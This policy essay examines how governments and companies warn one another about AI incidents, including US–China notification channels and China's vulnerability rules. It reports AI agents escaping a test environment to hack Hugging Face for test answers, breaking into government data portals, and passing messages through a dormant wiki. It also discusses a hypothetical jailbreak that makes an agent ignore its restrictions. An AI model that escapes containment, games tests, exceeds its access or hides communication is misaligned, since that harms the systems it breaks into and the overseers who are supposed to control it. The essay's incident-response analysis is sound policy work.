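Services Australia did not need a final count of the affected websites to close a hole in its own server. Wanting more facts was still understandable, because the count did change. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese mentioned three other websites that the agents may have interacted with. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state websites, including the Medicare portal.

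An allied channel could have helped only if OpenAI had told some government earlier. If it had told CAISI on 12 August, and the warning had taken three days to reach Services Australia through the ASD, staff would have known on 15 August instead of 11 September, 27 days sooner. It is not public whether any American agency knew in August. OpenAI could also have written to the ASD itself, so the main obstacle was the company's decision to wait.

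Allies might have gained more by warning each other about the pattern. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had also reached data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Like the Medicare portal, these agencies publish a lot of data that a research agent might want. The first government to learn of such a case could have told its partners that an agent may try to break in when a data portal refuses a request, and the partners could then have searched their own logs. This warning would reveal no jailbreak or intelligence source, but it is not publicly known whether anyone sent it.

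### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find answers to the test there.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. By the time it published the disclosure, Hugging Face had closed the security holes, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them. Much of the containment was therefore complete before anyone knew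 who was responsible.

OpenAI took four more days to work that out. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and within six hours staff began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled them by the time OpenAI asked, because an attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also seen the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its own investigation.

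If Hugging Face already had that server name on 16 July, sharing it sooner could have brought recognition forward by up to four days. This would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents used keys left over from the earlier break-in to get deeper into OpenAI's infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. Both companies are based in the United States, so they needed a faster domestic channel more than one between allied countries.

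OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken over a software server with administrator powers. They shut it down, put mitigations in place and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI had detected the activity but did not recognise how serious it was. An outside reviewer might have been more alarmed, but none appears to have had the information.

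Less is known about which governments heard about the incident, and when. Hugging Face does not name the law enforcement agencies it told. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) mentions the FBI, but in a summary written by an AI system. The FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI's account of its initial response covers its contacts with Hugging Face, a software supplier and outside experts, but does not mention notifying a government. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the company may not have had a legal duty to do so.

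At least one foreign response team seems to have relied on Hugging Face's public announcement. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) summarised it for Thai readers on 21 July, five days after it was published. Allies may have received more in private, but CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that even American senators were still asking for details in September, and that one complained that OpenAI had redacted important parts of its account.

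### What ransomware warnings show

Governments have more experience warning each other about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Criminals often break in some time before they encrypt anything. CISA began sending pre-ransomware notifications in late 2022 to warn victims during that gap.

1. A security researcher, threat intelligence company or infrastructure provider notices signs of an intrusion and tells CISA.
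2. CISA's field staff contact the victim and explain what to do. According to SANS, a security training organisation, this can take less than an hour.
3. If the victim is abroad, CISA works with a partner response team in that country to deliver the warning.

CISA sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023 and shared 294 of them with 27 partner countries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It sent more than 2,100 in 2024. The programme shows that governments can routinely pass urgent warnings across borders, at least when the warning concerns a specific victim and both sides know what to do with it.

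The programme's effect is much less certain. CISA claims that early alerts prevented encryption at at least 154 healthcare organisations in 2023. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that "more than 150" American healthcare organisations received a warning at all. If both figures are right, nearly every warning in that sector prevented encryption, including any that arrived too late or went to an organisation the criminals would have abandoned anyway. It seems more likely that CISA counted some warnings as successes without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

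The estimate of money saved has the same weakness. A CISA official told SANS that more than 4,300 warnings had potentially prevented $9 billion in damage, or about $2.1 million per warning. Checking that estimate would require knowing how often attackers encrypted the data of similar organisations that received no warning. The count of 294 shared alerts also doesn't show how many foreign victims acted in time.

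The programme also depends on tips. In an early description, CISA staff wrote, "Without these tips, there are no notifications!" For AI incidents, the best source of tips is usually the developer, which may hesitate because it could be reporting its own failure. A threat intelligence company that reports ransomware at another organisation doesn't have that reason to hesitate.

A warning may also need to arrive sooner to be useful when AI is involved. SecurityWeek quotes Clayton Romans, a CISA official, on the value of the time between a ransomware intrusion and the encryption of data. The agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one part of its systems to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A call within an hour could have interrupted them, but an email delayed by a day and a half would have arrived after they had finished. The student's jailbreak leaves more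 time, because officials can warn hospitals before anyone has used it.

### Why warnings arrive late

Officials may not want to act on a warning until they have checked it. At Services Australia, staff saw OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon, began checking it on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. A false report could have led them to close a working service unnecessarily.

But officials should sometimes act on a warning before staff have checked it. Suppose p is the probability that the warning is true, H is the harm from leaving a real hole open during the check, and C is the harm from acting at once. Officials should act first if pH is larger than C. If closing a statistics portal over a weekend does 1 unit of harm and leaving a real hole open does 20, they should close the portal whenever the warning has more than a 5% chance of being true. If closing a hospital's booking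 system does 15 units of harm and leaving a real hole open still does 20, the chance must be more than 75%.

OpenAI's email described a failure by its own model and offered supporting evidence, so the chance that the warning was real was probably well above 5%. Closing the portal on the Friday would have been reasonable, although the delay seems to have done no harm. False alarms make such decisions harder over time, because each one makes officials less confident in the next warning from the same source. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If many of the early notices turned out to be trivial, recipients might be slower to read the later ones.

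Internal approval takes time too. According to Information Age's timeline, a detailed brief for the responsible minister was going through Services Australia's clearance process on 18 September, the day before the prime minister's office heard about the incident. An official submission that day described the incident as "classified" but low impact. The released documents don't show that the classification delayed anyone. These reviews probably take longer when a warning draws on an intelligence source, but there is no public data on this for AI.

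The need for consent could also have delayed a public warning. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. He had a good reason, since ministers needed time to prepare. But if the Australian government had been slow to agree, other governments with similar portals would have waited longer for the warning. The timetable jailbreak has a longer chain of consent, from the student to Marlow to the British government, and any of them could be unavailable.

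Agencies may also forget who else could help. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute for nine days. When a ministerial adviser asked about it, McDonald answered that the agency had focused on verifying the breach, limiting it and searching for further activity. Those were sensible first steps, but the institute had an agreement with Britain's AISI, whose own test agents had targeted real people in July. AISI staff might have been able to suggest what to look for in the logs.

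### Contacts and drills

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. The agency has a 24-hour operations centre, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked daily, and they did not see it until Friday afternoon, just before the weekend.

A contact agreed in advance might have saved about four days. If OpenAI had called the operations centre directly, and staff had worked as fast as they did from Monday morning to Tuesday evening (about 33 hours), they would have taken the portal offline around midday on Friday instead of at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. This estimate is rough, because different staff might have worked on it at night. The saving is also small compared with the 29 days that OpenAI waited before sending the email.

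The ChatGPT Agent case fits the same explanation. CAISI and OpenAI already had a testing agreement, so the testers knew whom to call, and OpenAI's staff had reason to take the call seriously. Services Australia had not been working with the company that sent it a report. But it was also dealing with an old system, while OpenAI was fixing its own current product, so the difference in speed cannot all be due to better contacts.

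A contact list can also go out of date, which is one reason to hold drills. For example, AISI could send an invented jailbreak report to Lisbon at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and time how long it takes for someone with the authority to send out the filter to read it. The drill might reveal problems that are easy to fix before an attack. The Portuguese officer on call might be unable to open the file, or a lawyer in London might be the only person who can approve its release to a private hospital.

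There is little public evidence on how much drills speed up the response to AI incidents. The closest evidence from ordinary cybersecurity is the 2012 exercise in which better-prepared European response teams did better. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked shared response plans third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities and information sharing sixth. They may be right, since a warning is of little use to an agency that hasn't decided who should act on it. But their ranking doesn't measure how much time a plan saves.

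Companies are making similar changes. Hugging Face now aims to page an employee within minutes of a serious alert on any day of the week. OpenAI is defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, and who decides when to pause a test or coordinate notices to affected organisations. OpenAI's change more directly addresses what went wrong in June and July, when its staff saw the alerts but did not permanently stop the tests.

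### How to measure the effect for AI

Measuring whether sharing speeds up incident response first requires a record of when each stage of the response ended. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to ask developers how long detection and mitigation took, and how quickly they told affected parties. These dates are often missing. For example, TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents used a dormant website to pass messages to one another for two months, until outside researchers found out. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI took to notify it.

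Even with complete dates, comparing incidents that had a foreign warning with those that didn't could overstate how much warnings speed up the response. Allies are more likely to warn each other about serious incidents, and victims respond faster to those anyway.

An experiment could avoid this problem. Suppose a developer has found security holes in many organisations' systems, as OpenAI did. The developer emails every organisation at once, and national response teams also call a randomly chosen half of them. Researchers compare how many organisations in each group close the hole within five days. Every organisation gets a warning, and the random choice makes it unlikely that one group's cases are much more serious than the other's.

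The experiment would need a fairly large number of incidents. If calls raised the share of holes closed within five days from 50% to 70%, researchers would need roughly 90 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 in each group, about the number OpenAI notified, they could reliably detect only a larger effect, such as a rise from 50% to 76%. Several developers would probably have to pool their cases.

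This design tests notification and the stages after it, but not detection, because an incident must be noticed before it can be enrolled. To test detection, governments could plant harmless simulated attacks in partners' test systems and warn half of the partners what to look for. They should also record how much staff time the warnings took, how many false alarms followed and whether any details leaked. A warning that saves a hospital nine days could still do more harm than good if it gives the jailbreak to someone who would not otherwise have found it.

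## Incident notification between rival governments

Allies warn each other mostly so that victims can respond sooner. Rivals care less about each other's victims, but they don't want an accident to be mistaken for an attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither government's announcement mentioned AI vulnerabilities. A government could sensibly tell a rival about an incident while keeping the flaw that caused it secret.

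### Telling a rival what happened but not how

Suppose an American freight company plans its deliveries with an AI agent built on Marlow 4. A manager writes the day's tasks as a railway timetable. The format happens to work like the student's jailbreak, and the agent stops following its restrictions. Looking for free train slots, it breaks into the signalling network of a railway in Chengdu. The railway's staff see an intruder with an American IP address in a system that can stop trains.

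The break-in is the incident, and Marlow 4's weakness to timetables is the vulnerability. If Washington reports only the break-in, Beijing learns little that it couldn't eventually find in the railway's logs, and it has a reason to wait before retaliating. If Washington also explains the timetable jailbreak, Beijing gets a method that works against every American hospital and company running Marlow 4. If American officials learned of the jailbreak from Britain, originator control also forbids them to pass it on without Britain's consent.

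In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The agreement did not require either country to explain what had gone wrong inside the weapon.

In practice, an incident can reveal the flaw behind it. In an incident involving a railway, for example, the AI agent may have left its working notes, including its timetable, on the railway's servers. Several notices about the same model would also show a rival government which model to examine for flaws.

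Some flaws are worth reporting even to a rival. If an American tester finds that a Chinese open-weight model obeys instructions hidden in documents, the Chinese developer is best placed to repair it, and American companies that run the model would benefit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares areas of research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It suggests that shared protocols and verification methods may be suitable. By the same criteria, a common format for incident notices would probably be suitable, but a working jailbreak for a widely used model would not.

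### The record of the US–China channel

The United States and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). The idea of a notification channel became public on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan. He proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Before the talks, Nikkei had reported that the Americans also wanted laboratories in both countries to share threat information. Neither government included such sharing in its announcement.

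The White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence). China's State Council used almost the same words a day later, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the next session would take place "by November", while the State Council said "in November".

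The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement should matter little as long as both governments mean the same technology.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade talks, run the dialogue. They held the first session during the September negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement relayed in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore has powerful sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could disrupt it. Separately, the Chinese and American militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), so an incident involving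 a military agent might go through a different channel.

The US government was careful to keep its commitment small. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release.

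Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said in the interview that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

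None of these accounts mentions that the channel has opened or been used. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What the two governments have not defined

Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or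 economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Chengdu break-in meets Triolo's threshold as soon as the agent gains access, but it would meet Chan's only if it caused serious harm.

A low threshold gives earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials in Beijing might stop reading them carefully.

It is also unclear which country has to notify the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes Bessent as wanting each side to warn the other promptly about incidents involving "its models". The agent in Chengdu runs on a British model and works for an American company. If the duty to notify depended on whose model was involved, it would fall to Britain, which isn't part of the arrangement, and the United States would have nothing to report. A rule based on who operates the agent would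 fit this case better.

The two governments also have not said who will answer incident notifications. Having someone to call has not guaranteed a response in past crises. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing with authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Triolo suggests assigning dedicated technical staff to answer, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks that news of incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

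The governments have published no deadline for a notice and no rules on protecting its contents. A deadline would do little good unless officials heard about incidents in time to meet it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that leading AI companies in both countries don't give their governments the information the channel would need. American companies have no federal duty to report. China's government has wide authority over its companies but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or records.

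### The first notice about Chengdu

Washington can send a first notice before it understands the whole incident. The notice needs to give Beijing enough information to find the agent, distinguish it from other intruders and reach an American official before responding. The wording, times and details in the table are invented.

| Part of the notice | What Washington might write | What it can omit |
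|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent run by an American company entered your railway's signalling network at 02:10 UTC. | How Washington found out |
| Intent | Nobody instructed it to enter, as far as we know. No US government body operates it. | The company's name, at first |
| Identification | It uses the two network addresses below and an account called "slots7". | The model's name and the prompt |
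| Effects | It read signal settings. We don't know whether it changed any. | A full assessment of the damage |
| Containment | The company will cut its connection at 06:00 UTC. | How the company's controls work |
| Next step | Please keep your logs and call the number below. We will write again at 09:00 UTC. | The cause |

Speed matters when notifying China of an incident because Beijing may already know about it. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. If the other government's notice arrives a day later, Chinese officials may have spent that day preparing to respond to an attack.

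Beijing has several reasons to doubt the notice. A government caught attacking a railway would also call the attack an accident. Armies move by rail, so the signalling network would be a useful target. Washington doesn't explain in the notice why a freight-planning program would break into a signalling system. Washington could also be mistaken, because it is probably repeating what the company told it.

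Suppose Chinese analysts think that 20 of every 100 such intrusions are accidents and 80 are attacks. They expect Washington to send a notice in 90% of accidents, and in 30% of attacks as a cover story. Of every 100 intrusions, 18 would then be accidents with a notice and 24 would be attacks with one. A notice would therefore raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to 18 in 42, or about 43%, which would reassure them only a little because an attack would still be more likely.

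A notice that arrives before the railway has detected a problem is more convincing, because an attacker has little reason to reveal an operation that is going well. If early notices arrived in 45% of accidents and 5% of attacks, Beijing would expect 9 accidents and 4 attacks among the cases with an early notice, so the chance of an accident would be about 69%.

Details that Beijing can check also help. If the two addresses and the account name match the railway's logs, and the traffic stops at 06:00 as promised, Beijing knows that Washington can reach whoever controls the agent. This doesn't prove that the break-in was an accident. Washington could offer to explain the cause once developers have blocked the timetable trick, but if the jailbreak has no complete fix, Beijing might wait a long time for the explanation.

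### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

China's rules on software flaws make it harder to share a vulnerability with anyone in China without also sharing it with the Chinese state. Three agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the rules in July 2021 as the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. The provisions took effect that September and still appear to be in force. A revised version of the Cybersecurity Law, on which their penalties are based, took effect in January 2026.

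Under Article 7, a company that provides a hardware or software product must report a flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering or learning of it, a requirement usually called the 48-hour rule. The report must name the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical features, its harm and how widely it applies. The company need not have a fix by then.

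Article 9 bars people who find or collect flaws from giving unpublished details to organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's provider. They must also generally wait for the provider's fix before publishing. Article 10 encourages them to send their findings to several state databases. One belongs to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which outside researchers identify as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

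Suppose a researcher in Shanghai, rather than the doctoral student, had found the timetable jailbreak. If the rules cover it, she could tell Marlow, because it provides the product, but not AISI, CAISSI or a second foreign developer whose model has the same weakness. The rules appear to restrict private finders rather than the Chinese government, so officials could still pass her finding to Washington.

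An American tester who reports a flaw to a Chinese developer should expect the ministry to have it within two days. Even if the tester asks for secrecy, the developer cannot lawfully promise to keep the flaw from the state. Coordinated disclosure to a Chinese company therefore involves the government much earlier than is usual elsewhere.

The rules don't mention AI models, so it is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a "security vulnerability". The same uncertainty exists under the American law on cyber threat indicators.

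China has enforced its vulnerability-reporting rules even where it was unclear that they applied. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to the American foundation that maintains it, which let the foundation start work on a fix for all users. The following month China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. Alibaba was not Log4j's provider, so Article 7 of the rules did not clearly require a report. The penalty gave Chinese companies a reason to report future flaws to the state early.

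Microsoft suggested in 2022 that a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws was probably an effect of the first year of China's reporting rules. The timing fits, but the hackers could also have found more flaws themselves. The rules still give a rival good reason to be careful, since the ministry gets details before most users can protect themselves. The US government can also withhold flaws for its own use, but it does not generally require companies to report every flaw to it within two days.

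### What nuclear accidents and epidemics can teach

Rival states already have duties to notify each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months. The World Health Organization strengthened its International Health Regulations in 2005, after China was slow to report SARS.

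| | Nuclear convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that releases, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety | An event that may be an international public health emergency, judged mainly by four questions about severity, novelty, spread and effects on trade or travel |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
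| Verification | No right to inspect; the state should answer reasonable questions promptly | WHO can follow up unofficial reports; the state owes a first reply within 24 hours |
| Compliance | Few tests, including an unexplained release in 2017 | Many notifications, but serious delays in some cases |

AI negotiators could adapt the nuclear convention's trigger and its list of what a notice must contain. A notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later updates include its assumed cause and likely development. A state can supply some details in confidence. States also name contact points that the International Atomic Energy Agency can reach at any time, and a similar arrangement for AI would answer Wu's question about who sits at each end.

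It is hard to judge how well governments meet their duty to notify each other of nuclear accidents, because serious accidents are rare. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident and no government notified others that it was the source. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to threaten health, so one could argue that the duty never applied. A vague threshold for reporting AI incidents would give governments similar excuses.

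The comparison fails mainly because radiation can be traced to its source. A government that hides a large release must expect its neighbours to measure it. An AI agent can enter a foreign network through rented computers in a third country, and the victim may never find out who ran it. A reactor leak also rarely looks like an attack, and what Washington and Beijing most want to avoid is mistaking an accident for one. The convention makes notification voluntary where nuclear weapons are involved, and some of the hardest cases for an AI channel would involve military systems.

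The health rules deal better with a government that stays quiet, because WHO can ask for information without waiting for a notice. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, later than the rules intend. The US–China channel has no neutral body that could make such a request, and companies hold most of the records.

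States can also suffer for complying. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. If a government reports a runaway agent, other countries might ban products from the agent's developer. This risk is another reason to keep names out of a first notice.

Scientists need a new virus's genetic sequence to make tests and vaccines, so health officials want it published quickly, despite some risk of misuse. But a working jailbreak helps anyone who wants to use it, as well as the developers who can block it. The health rules are therefore a better model for reporting an AI incident than for sharing the vulnerability behind it.

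### Reassurance, deception and silence

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, makes the basic case for the channel. If AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Judging by the invented numbers for Chengdu, one message wouldn't settle the matter. But officials who think an accident is about as likely as an attack have much more reason to check before retaliating than officials who are 80% sure of an attack.

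The channel could also give both governments a reason to watch their own developers more closely. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for now is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

The main argument against the channel is the risk of deception. An attacker could use a false notice to buy time, or send a warning about an invented agent and watch how the other side searches for it. The risk of losing future cooperation may not deter this, because rivals often won't be able to tell a deliberately false notice from an honest mistake.

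An honest notice can also expose weaknesses. Beijing would learn from it that an American company lost control of an agent. The railway's engineers would start looking for intruders and could discover any American spies in the same network. Officials who know this may advise against sending the notice, and outsiders could not find out that they had.

The channel also changes what Beijing can infer from Washington's silence. With the same numbers as before, Washington stays silent in 2 of the 20 accidents and 56 of the 80 attacks. If Beijing hears nothing, it should put the chance of an accident at about 3%, down from 20% with no channel. But Washington may be silent because it doesn't know about the incident. A developer can take weeks to notice one, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese railway, Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack,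 so an unreliable channel could leave both countries worse off than having none. Beijing could avoid this mistake by taking into account how little American developers have to report to their government, but it would then learn almost nothing from silence.

A notification channel is most likely to help if it has a narrow trigger, such as an AI agent inside critical infrastructure, and if developers on both sides must report those cases to their governments within hours. Neither condition has been met. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship between the two governments allows.

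The United States and China could send each other test messages to find out whether anyone answers, without revealing anything about either country's models. American and Russian operators test the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour with harmless passages of text.
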